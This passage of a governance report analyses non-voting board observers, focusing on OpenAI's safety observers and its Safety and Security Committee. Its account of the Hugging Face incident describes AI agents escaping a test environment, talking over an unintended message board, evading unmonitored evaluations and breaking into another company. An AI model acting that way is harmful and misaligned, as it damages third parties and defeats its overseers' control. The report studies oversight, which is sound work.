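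Hershkop and colleagues also recommended that the liaison show the committee the talking points for the board in advance. A liaison who summarises a long document has to leave things out, and the directors may never read the original. If the committee sees the summary first, it can correct mistakes or misleading emphasis.

### How much of this applies to a lone expert?

The liaison's influence probably comes largely from the committee. The liaison sends the board each report 48 hours before the committee publishes it, so the directors know that outsiders will soon read the advice whether or not they follow it. If they ignore it, the committee can use the tracker to ask about its progress. If the liaison leaves, the committee appoints someone else, and the advice remains on the record. When Mohan stepped down in October 2018 after ten years, his successor, Merike Kaeo, joined the board's technical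 and risk committees (ICANN's *October 2018, Barcelona SSAC Report* (2018)). She had sat in on the technical committee's meeting about the root key the month before.

A company that invites a single expert gets the expertise without this pressure. It can choose someone agreeable, keep the advice confidential and leave the seat empty when the expert's term ends. OpenAI's observers are backed by a standing body, the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not an outside group of specialists that chooses its own representative.

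ICANN's board is also easier to advise than a commercial developer's. Its directors and its security committee both want the domain-name system to keep working, so their disagreements are mostly about facts and timing. ICANN has no competitor that might change the root key first. It can publish most of its technical plans, whereas a developer would treat many of the equivalent documents as trade secrets. Expert advisers without a vote are most likely to succeed under these conditions, so ICANN's experience is much weaker evidence of what happens when following safety advice would make a company lose its lead over a rival.

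### In-Q-Tel's observers in technology companies

In-Q-Tel invests money from the Central Intelligence Agency in start-ups whose technology could be useful to US intelligence agencies. In slides describing its approach, In-Q-Tel (2024) calls itself a "non-controlling investor", says that it invests alongside venture capital firms, and lists "Board Observer/information rights" among its usual terms.

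How often In-Q-Tel takes an observer seat is hard to establish, because some of its investments are secret and it declined to discuss numbers with Fortune (2025). Fortune estimated from tax records that it had invested at least $1.8 billion since it began. The slides suggest that observer rights are a normal part of its deals, but an In-Q-Tel job advertisement says that a partner will act as its observer on "targeted investments", so it may use the seats for only some of its companies.

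The advertisement describes the observer's work mainly as helping the company. The partner explains In-Q-Tel's methods and the intelligence agencies to the start-up, and helps it get the most out of the relationship. In-Q-Tel promises the agencies early access to new technology, so an observer who knows what the company plans to build can presumably also tell them what will soon be available. This work is more like managing an important customer account than supervising a board.

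Start-ups and their other investors accept observers from In-Q-Tel, which cares about national security as well as financial returns, so a purpose beyond profit does not make a seat unacceptable. But companies have good reasons to listen to In-Q-Tel, which provides money and a route to government contracts. Fortune notes that other investors often follow when it finds a promising company. A safety expert who asks for a delay has nothing comparable to offer. In-Q-Tel's observers also normally want the company's product to succeed, so they may seldom have to oppose management on the kind of question a safety expert is there to raise.

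### Employees' seats in Norway and France

Under the *Norwegian Public Limited Liability Companies Act* (1997), a majority of the employees in a public company with more than 30 staff can demand the right to elect one director and one non-voting observer from among themselves. If the company has more than 50 staff, they can instead demand the right to elect up to a third of the directors, and at least two. These rules apply to companies without a corporate assembly, a separate body that elects the board and supervises its work.

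A company with more than 200 employees that has agreed to do without a corporate assembly must let its employees elect one additional director or two observers. The law therefore allows two non-voting observers in place of one voting director, but this ratio is a political compromise and doesn't measure their influence.

Norway's *State Owned Enterprises Act* (1991) contains a similar rule for enterprises that have averaged more than 30 employees over three years, except that two-thirds of the workforce must demand the seats. Under both laws, the observer in a smaller company sits beside a director elected by the same employees. That director can vote, ask for a document or insist that the board answer the observer's question. An observer who is the only safety expert in the room has no such ally, so a company that wanted to copy the Norwegian arrangement would need at least one voting director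 with safety expertise.

Where a Norwegian company has a corporate assembly, the law lets both members and observers at its meetings demand information about the company's affairs "to the extent that they deem necessary". Observers can therefore decide what information they need, even though they have no vote. An American board observer typically gets what the company gives its board, except for material the company may withhold. A clause like Norway's could let a safety expert demand test results and incident reports that management had not put in the board papers.

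French law lets employee delegates attend a company's board meetings in an advisory role, without making them directors. The delegates come from the works council, now called the social and economic committee. The Labour Code entitles them to the same documents as board members. They can also submit the committee's requests to the board, which must give a reasoned response.

Research on employees in the boardroom has mostly concerned directors who can vote, and it provides little evidence about what an observer adds. The Norwegian rules show why the effects of directors and observers are hard to separate. When a company passes 30 employees, its staff can gain a director and an observer at the same time, so comparing companies just above and below that size would measure both together. Comparing companies just above and below 50 employees would be more informative. On a board of six, the employees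 could go from one director and one observer to two directors, which changes how many of them can vote but not how many are in the room. A researcher would still need to know which workforces had used their rights, and whether other rules also changed at 50 employees.

Employees' representatives have two advantages over an outside expert. They work in the company every day, so they can compare a board paper with what their colleagues tell them. Their colleagues also elected them, and management depends on those colleagues' cooperation. But the representatives may not want to delay a product that their jobs and pay depend on. An outside expert is freer to recommend a delay.

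AI developers could easily copy the French duty to respond. A developer could promise that its board will answer a safety observer's written recommendations within a fixed time and give reasons for any it rejects. The board could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to discuss it first, and the observer could challenge the board's reasons at the next meeting.

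## What rights and powers do OpenAI's safety observers have?

Unlike ICANN's liaisons, OpenAI's two safety observers have a vote elsewhere in the same organisation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, attend the board meetings of OpenAI Group without a vote. Both are also voting directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, and both sit on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Their formal power comes from those two positions, and the observer seat mainly lets them know what the company is doing.

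### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed its plans for about a year. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

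The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. As long as it keeps these shares, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can replace those directors at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also held 26 per cent of the company's ordinary shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

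Shareholders can remove directors too. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates critical of the change, explains that removal requires a two-thirds vote and that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 per cent against a removal, holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support it.

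Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. All except Kolter also became directors of OpenAI Group. OpenAI said it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 the Foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Christiano's appointment in September brought the Foundation's board to 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

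This overlap makes the Foundation's power to replace directors less useful than it looks. If Kolter wanted to remove a director of OpenAI Group, he would need a majority of the Foundation's board, where nine of the 11 members, including that director, also sit on the Group's board. Not For Private Gain warned that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company.

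### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The safety commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the nonprofit signed in return for the attorney general agreeing not to object to the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarised in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

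Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's version is the same in substance. The company had to put the rule in its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

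But the certificate does not define safety and security, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out. Delaying a model because it could help someone make a weapon is clearly a safety and security decision. Decisions about the safety team's budget, a contract with the Pentagon, or a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor might not qualify. If the directors treat one of these as a business matter, they can again weigh profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

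Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC within the Foundation and makes it responsible for overseeing safety and security in model development and deployment. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The company therefore needs the committee's approval, whereas an ordinary observer would have to persuade the company's board.

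The attorney general is entitled to a copy of this contract, but OpenAI has not published it. OpenAI also has not published the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that lists the committee's powers, as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a review of how well OpenAI had kept its promises. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly which actions need approval, or what happens if the company acts without it. OpenAI Group would presumably be in breach of contract, but the Foundation would have to enforce the contract against a company that most of the Foundation's directors also run.

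Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Delaware's summary describes the same power to halt a release. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

Release is the only activity that paragraph 11 expressly allows the SSC to halt, but a model can do damage earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The SSC may still be able to stop a test, because it oversees development as well as deployment and such an order could count as reducing a risk.

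According to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements made those powers harder for OpenAI to take away, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### Kolter's rights as an observer

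Before the restructuring, Kolter sat on the board that governed all of OpenAI. Leaving him off OpenAI Group's new board could have cut him off from much of the company's business. Paragraph 10 prevents this by giving the chair of the SSC "full observation rights" on that board. The right belongs to the office, so it will pass to Kolter's successor. The chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group.

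The chair may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, whereas the venture capital industry's model clause covers only board meetings. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to have separate committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. An observer at the pay committee could learn, for example, whether executives earn more if a model launches on time.

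Kolter's right also has no end date and, unlike the model clause, does not lapse when the company first sells shares to the public. Not For Private Gain has still asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would continue after a stock-market listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

As chair, Kolter has a right to everything "regularly shared" with OpenAI Group's board, whatever the subject, and to any additional information the board receives about the safety and security of AI. That excludes a one-off paper on another subject, such as a huge computing contract that the company could afford only if its next model launched on schedule. Kolter could still attend the meeting where the directors discussed the contract and ask for the paper, but paragraph 10 does not clearly entitle him to it.

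It is also unclear whether Kolter is entitled to papers that go only to a committee. California's wording covers information shared with "the PBC Board", meaning the board of OpenAI Group. The Delaware Department of Justice refers to information shared with "PBC directors", which more naturally includes papers that only some directors received. The difference may be accidental, but Kolter could reasonably cite Delaware's wording if he were refused such papers.

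Neither paragraph 10 nor Delaware's summary contains any of the model clause's exceptions. On a literal reading, Kolter may stay in the room while lawyers advise OpenAI Group's directors about a serious incident, whereas most observers would have to leave.

OpenAI's lawyers might not accept that reading, because the company could lose its privilege if Kolter is present, as Finjan did when Cisco's observer was. OpenAI would have a stronger argument for keeping privilege than Finjan did, because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group and is responsible for overseeing its safety, whereas Cisco was only an investor. American courts also often let a parent company and a wholly owned subsidiary share legal advice without losing privilege. But the Foundation owned only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's ordinary shares at the restructuring, so a cautious lawyer might still ask Kolter to leave.

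If that happened, Kolter could protest to the Foundation's board, but he might not be able to sue under the memorandum, because the parties to it are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The attorney general could sue but would first have to find out about it. His office is entitled to meet members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, but the memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the SSC.

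Paragraph 10, like most observer agreements, covers only what the company gives its board. Paragraph 13 could fill some of the gap. It entitles the Foundation to use OpenAI Group's staff, research and models, free of charge, where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could ask for engineers to question or for a model to test. But the right belongs to the Foundation, so Kolter might need the support of its board, which is made up mostly of OpenAI Group's directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

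### Christiano's seat

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. The announcement covered his observer role in one sentence, and no terms for the seat appear to be public. Paragraph 10 applies only to the chair of the SSC, so it gives Christiano no rights unless he succeeds Kolter. He may well attend the same meetings and read the same papers as Kolter, but that would be OpenAI's choice.

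| | Kolter | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Voting director | Voting director |
| SSC | Chair | Member |
| OpenAI Group's board | Observer | Observer |
| Basis of the observer seat | Paragraph 10 of the California memorandum | The Foundation's announcement |
| OpenAI Group's committee meetings | May attend all | No public terms |
| OpenAI Group's board papers | All regular papers, and anything else on safety | No public terms |
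| Could OpenAI end the seat by itself? | Not while he chairs the SSC | Apparently |

Some news reports misunderstood the role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The mistake is understandable, since the two people appointed before him did join both. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board and serving on the SSC, but did not mention the observer seat.

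### Does Christiano's appointment satisfy paragraph 14?

Paragraph 14 required "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within one year of the restructuring. Christiano, who serves only on that board, joined it seven weeks before the deadline of 28 October 2026. But he was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025. If "current" refers to the directors at that time, one of the seven who sat on both boards should have left OpenAI Group's board, and none did.

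OpenAI's description fits this stricter reading. When it restructured, OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board and observing OpenAI Group's. The word "transition" suggests that this director would already have been on OpenAI Group's board.

Delaware's version omits the word "current" and requires the Foundation's board to have at least two directors, including the SSC chair, who are not on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano clearly satisfies that, and it would be strange if two attorneys general who had coordinated their reviews wanted different results. OpenAI's critics read the requirement the same way. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to appoint somebody new with relevant expertise. The website *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh about the company, lists the requirement as met, though "just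 barely".

Christiano's appointment therefore probably satisfies paragraph 14, especially since "current" could also mean anyone who is a director at the deadline. But the reading affects how independent the Foundation's board is. If one of the original eight had left OpenAI Group's board and nothing else had changed, six of the Foundation's eight directors, or 75 per cent, would have sat on both boards. With the three new appointments, nine out of 11 do, or 82 per cent, which is not much lower than the original seven out of eight.

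The memorandum doesn't require this second director to be an observer. OpenAI added that role in its description of the structure. OpenAI could therefore end Christiano's observer seat and still comply with paragraph 14, as long as he or another director besides the chair served only on the Foundation's board.

### How the votes and the observer seat work together

Suppose management tells OpenAI Group's board that it has brought a launch forward by a month. As an observer, Kolter can ask which tests the company will have to shorten. As chair of the SSC, he can then take the matter to that committee, which has the power to delay the launch. The SSC had formally requested two delays by May 2026, according to Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial. Microsoft's observer could have asked the same question but had no committee with that power to take the matter to.

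The SSC presumably receives safety test results whether or not its members observe OpenAI Group's board. Observing the board also gives them the business context, such as why management wants an earlier launch and how much money depends on it. That helps the committee judge whether the company has a good reason to hurry and whether it is likely to ask for another exception.

Neither Kolter nor Christiano can halt a release alone. O'Brien reported in November 2025 that the SSC had four members and that all but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If nobody has left, Christiano is the fifth member. The committee's voting rule is not public, but if decisions take a majority of members, his arrival makes it easier to impose a new safety measure. A majority is three votes with either four or five members, so Kolter used to need two of the members who sit on both boards, while he and Christiano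 together need only one.

Christiano's vote helps less when the company has to ask the committee's permission than when the committee has to order the company to do something. On a committee of four, Kolter and one ally could block a launch because the other two members would be short of a majority, but on a committee of five, Kolter and Christiano would still need one more ally to block it.

The Foundation's full board, where the two observers have two of the 11 votes, could also weaken the SSC by changing its members. The memorandum requires the Foundation to warn the attorney general about changes to the SSC's authority, but doesn't mention changes to its membership.

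### Why keep safety experts off OpenAI Group's board?

Directors of OpenAI Group have to consider its shareholders' financial interests, except in safety decisions. Kolter and Christiano are directors only of the Foundation, so under paragraph 5 they owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is supposed to benefit. They can therefore argue for a delay without first deciding whether the question counts as safety or business. Shareholders also can't remove them from the Foundation's board, whereas a director of OpenAI Group who annoyed enough investors could lose the seat.

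The nine people on both boards have to keep two sets of duties separate. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on this from OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. *Not For Private Gain* doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could separate the two roles consistently. A Foundation director who has no role in running the company avoids that problem.

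But the Foundation has financial reasons to want OpenAI Group to grow quickly. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this bonus could bias the SSC towards releasing models sooner. Paragraph 8 forbids directors to consider any stockholder's financial interest, which should include the Foundation's, when making safety decisions. Still, Kolter and Christiano help to run a charity whose future grants depend on the company's success.

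The main objection to keeping them off the board is that other people then make the commercial decisions. OpenAI Group's directors choose its chief executive, approve its budget and decide how to raise money. These decisions can create a safety problem long before the SSC sees a finished model. If the board approves spending that only a fast launch can pay for, a later delay becomes far more expensive, even if nobody called the spending a safety decision.

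Kolter and Christiano have a say in a few of the largest commercial decisions. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, to change its stated purpose, or, with some exceptions, to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. Both men can vote when the Foundation's board considers such a request, although the nine directors who sit on both boards could outvote them. Unless an ordinary budget or a new computing contract also counts as a safety and security matter, they have no vote on it on either board and can only try to persuade OpenAI Group's directors, as any other observer would.

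## What has the arrangement at OpenAI achieved so far?

The Safety and Security Committee has delayed some of OpenAI's models, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. There is no public evidence that his observer seat has changed a decision or given him an early warning. The arrangement's hardest test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company. Staff saw signs of trouble eight weeks before OpenAI told the public, but nobody has disclosed when Kolter and his committee found out.

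### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, the committee also delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported the two formal requests.

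The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when, or for how long. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced in September 2024 that Kolter would chair an independent committee and that company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. He became an observer on OpenAI Group's board only when the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. He was an observer for the last six and a half of the roughly 20 months between the announcement and his testimony, so both formal delays could have come before he had the seat.

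O'Brien reported that in an interview a few days after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its work. It is therefore unclear whether the two delays came before or after the interview.

Even if the delays came later, the committee's authority over releases is enough to explain them. It is also enough to explain the delays caused by requests for data. Management can launch a product while it looks for a test result that an observer requested, but if Kolter's committee requests one, the model has to wait for the final review.

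The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management didn't mind. OpenAI was also defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so showing that a nonprofit committee could hold up its products helped its case. That is no reason to doubt Kolter's sworn testimony, but a delay could be anything from a two-day wait for a missing test result to a two-month wait for a new safeguard.

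### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off certain safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI never meant them to have, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

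OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the dates of the main warning signs. OpenAI's board papers are not public, so the last column of this table is an inference about the most they could have contained.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What board papers could have told an observer |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents had broken rules during training, if the team reported it upwards |
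| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and advised that the test need not stop | Staff had looked into an alert and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI added protections and resumed testing | A serious internal breach had occurred, and staff thought they had dealt with it |
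| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing about the attack |
| 19–20 July | Staff found suspicious activity and linked it to the attack | OpenAI's models had probably broken into another company |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, so for the next three days Kolter could not have learned more about the cause from board papers than from the news. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

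The entries for late June and early July are the most revealing. By 27 June, on-call staff had worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. A week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. The information had not reached the on-call staff's own leaders, and it would have had to pass through several more steps to reach the board papers. A voting director would have received the same papers as Kolter and been no better informed.

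OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals, and it is reviewing how it handles such cases. The company adds in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. Treating the incident as a security problem should not have kept it from Kolter's committee, which oversees both safety and security. But a security team that thinks it has fixed a faulty service may see no reason to tell a committee of directors.

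Not For Private Gain is more critical and calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Earlier incidents make any single alert look less remarkable, which may be why staff did not escalate the one in June. The employee's remark also suggests that the board needed regular counts of how often agents had got around their restrictions. An observer would have learned more from these than from a description of any one case.

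### Could better information rights have helped?

A rule requiring OpenAI to tell the board and its observers about every severe incident within three days probably would not have covered the events of May and June, because staff did not treat them as severe. It should have covered the breach found on 5 July. Kolter would have heard about that breach by 8 July, three days before agents began to break into Hugging Face's production systems. But OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, so he would have had to persuade somebody to stop them again. He also would not have learned about the message board, because OpenAI's leaders did not know about it.

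An expert could have found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring without hearing of any incident. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it later acknowledged that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In May, an observer could have asked which internal tests ran without monitors, and why. A board member without a technical background might not think to ask that. There is no public record of whether Kolter did.

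The committee's power over releases was also poorly suited to this incident, because the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The committee therefore had no upcoming release review at which to demand data about it. Kolter's other right, to observe OpenAI Group's board, covers the whole business, including unreleased models, but it could help only if somebody told the board.

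OpenAI publicly mentioned the committee's role on 24 July, three days after it disclosed the incident. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee must have known about the incident by then, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it had heard about the earlier failures or had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

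Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so readers cannot tell why staff let the June test continue or whether they considered telling anyone more senior. The California attorney general's office is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so more may come out. The office negotiated the committee's powers and has good reason to ask when the committee learned of the problem.

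### The training pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI made large changes after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that new safeguards, including greater use of AI models to monitor other models, would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20 per cent. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. It presented the pause and the safeguards as its own decisions. Kolter's committee may have pressed for them in private, but there is no public sign that it did.

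On 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on its forthcoming model Astra, because internal tests could not rule out that it had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. Kolter testified in May, so this slowdown cannot be one of the delays he described.

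The slowdown illustrates what an observer might add to the committee's work. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by about 59 per cent, but its allocation to other models rose by about 17 per cent, which made up for most of the fall (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). A committee that looked only at Astra would see a company slowing down, but someone who also attended the board meetings where directors discuss computing budgets would be more likely to notice that most of that computing power had moved to other models. No evidence has emerged that Kolter noticed or raised this.

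OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after slowing it down. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. The committee therefore presumably cleared Astra, but its reasons and any conditions it set are not public. Paul Christiano had no vote on the release, because OpenAI announced his appointment the following week.

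Without those reasons, it is impossible to say whether the committee examined Astra rigorously. The new safeguards may have satisfied it. But Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework did not yet specify any safeguards for models with critical abilities, even though OpenAI had promised to add them before a model developed such abilities. The coalition describes Astra's protections as "improvised at the moment of need". If that is right, the committee had no agreed standard to hold the company to and would have had to judge for itself how much protection was enough.

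### Does the committee have enough help?

Based on Kolter's testimony, Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review counts OpenAI as complying with the promise that the committee can halt releases. The review is more tentative about the observer seat, writing that Kolter "presumably" has observation rights. Even the people who follow these promises most closely have seen nothing to confirm how, or how often, he uses the seat.

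The main concern in the review is that the committee may lack the capacity to oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time board members with no known staff to help them, although the nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations. The nonprofit still had no chief executive. OpenAI has not published the scope of the committee's approval right, so the coalition asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

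OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the review, but testimony at the trial suggests how it might respond. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the for-profit company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Lopatto and Field reported that Kolter told the court about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. A small committee can reasonably rely on those specialists instead of repeating their research, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit was not designed to do safety research.

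Relying on the 200 specialists is riskier when the committee has to judge the company's own conduct, because they work for the managers whose decisions it reviews. A few people who worked only for the committee could read the incident logs, follow up unanswered questions between meetings and tell Kolter which summaries left something out. Without such staff, he has to do that work himself while running a university department.

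A reorganisation may have made the committee's task harder. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate senior staff now lead the work on subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. This could give the committee deeper knowledge of each subject, but the committee would depend heavily on the head of safety for the overall picture unless its members also spoke to the people who report to her.

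The coalition's criticism should be discounted somewhat, because its members campaigned against the restructuring and can report only what is public. OpenAI could have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it. But one signatory, Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the arrangement, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later he could find no evidence that it had hired any.

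### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety. The following week they wrote to Kolter's committee and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside safety organisations.

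The letter gives only one side's account, and without OpenAI's evidence, readers cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Readers can partly infer OpenAI's case against the three from what they deny. They say they did not leak information to the press about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and did not believe any of their contacts with outsiders went beyond their jobs. Wang also describes accidentally opening a sensitive email to an executive, through access she had asked the IT department to remove, and reporting it within minutes.

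But the letter helps show how news reaches the people who oversee OpenAI. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. An observer who doubted management's summary of the attack would have wanted to talk to both of them. Balesni writes that he had talked to board members and senior executives about a proposal for AI companies to keep their models easy to monitor. So some directors did hear directly from safety staff, though he does not say which directors.

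Those conversations depend on trust. If employees think they could lose their jobs for misjudging what they may share, they will be more careful with everyone, including directors. Kolter would still receive every document he was entitled to, but he might never learn what staff had withheld.

It is also unclear whether the committee's authority extends to dismissals like these. Removing people who investigate safety incidents could affect safety as much as changing a test, but a company would normally treat it as a personnel matter. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the dismissals beforehand or had any say in them. If OpenAI Group's directors discussed them at a board meeting, Kolter had a right to attend.

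In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the assessments had begun, with four organisations including METR. The letter may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to back out, but Sam Altman had already made the promise on 12 September, before the dismissals. The committee may also have supported the plan, but neither the letter nor the timing is evidence that it did.

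### The missing mission report

The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report "at least annually" on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report about a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The memorandum's wording leaves the exact deadline slightly open to dispute.

Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover how the committee had used its powers, what resources it had, and how OpenAI had told it about safety incidents. OpenAI has published other material on its precautions, such as *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, which has a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them. Such documents help explain the company's procedures, but they don't replace an account of how the nonprofit has supervised the company.

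Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Kolter's committee could add a similar commentary to OpenAI's report. It could give the dates of its two formal delays and say whether it was told promptly about the events of May and June, without publishing anything that would help a competitor or an attacker.

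### Separating the veto from the observer seat

The committee's authority best explains the delays and the committee's role in clearing Astra. No public outcome can be credited to the observer seat alone. The seat may still be useful, since its effects would be hard to see even if it worked well. If something Kolter heard at a board meeting led the committee to ask for more test data, outsiders would see only the committee's delay.

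Comparing the periods before and after October 2025 would not solve the problem either. The observer seat was meant to preserve the access Kolter had as a director before the restructuring, so if it has worked, the committee is about as well informed as it was then. A fall in the number of delays could mean that Kolter was hearing less, or that OpenAI was bringing the committee safer models.

Christiano's experience is no better as evidence, because he has been an observer for less than three months and joined the committee at the same time. In his statement on joining, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, Kolter's sworn testimony is some evidence for the committee's veto, but there is no evidence yet on the observer seats. To provide it, OpenAI would have to disclose at least one case in which an observer learned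 something at a board meeting that the committee had not been told, and what the committee then did about it.

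## Can an expert who takes the seat still speak in public?

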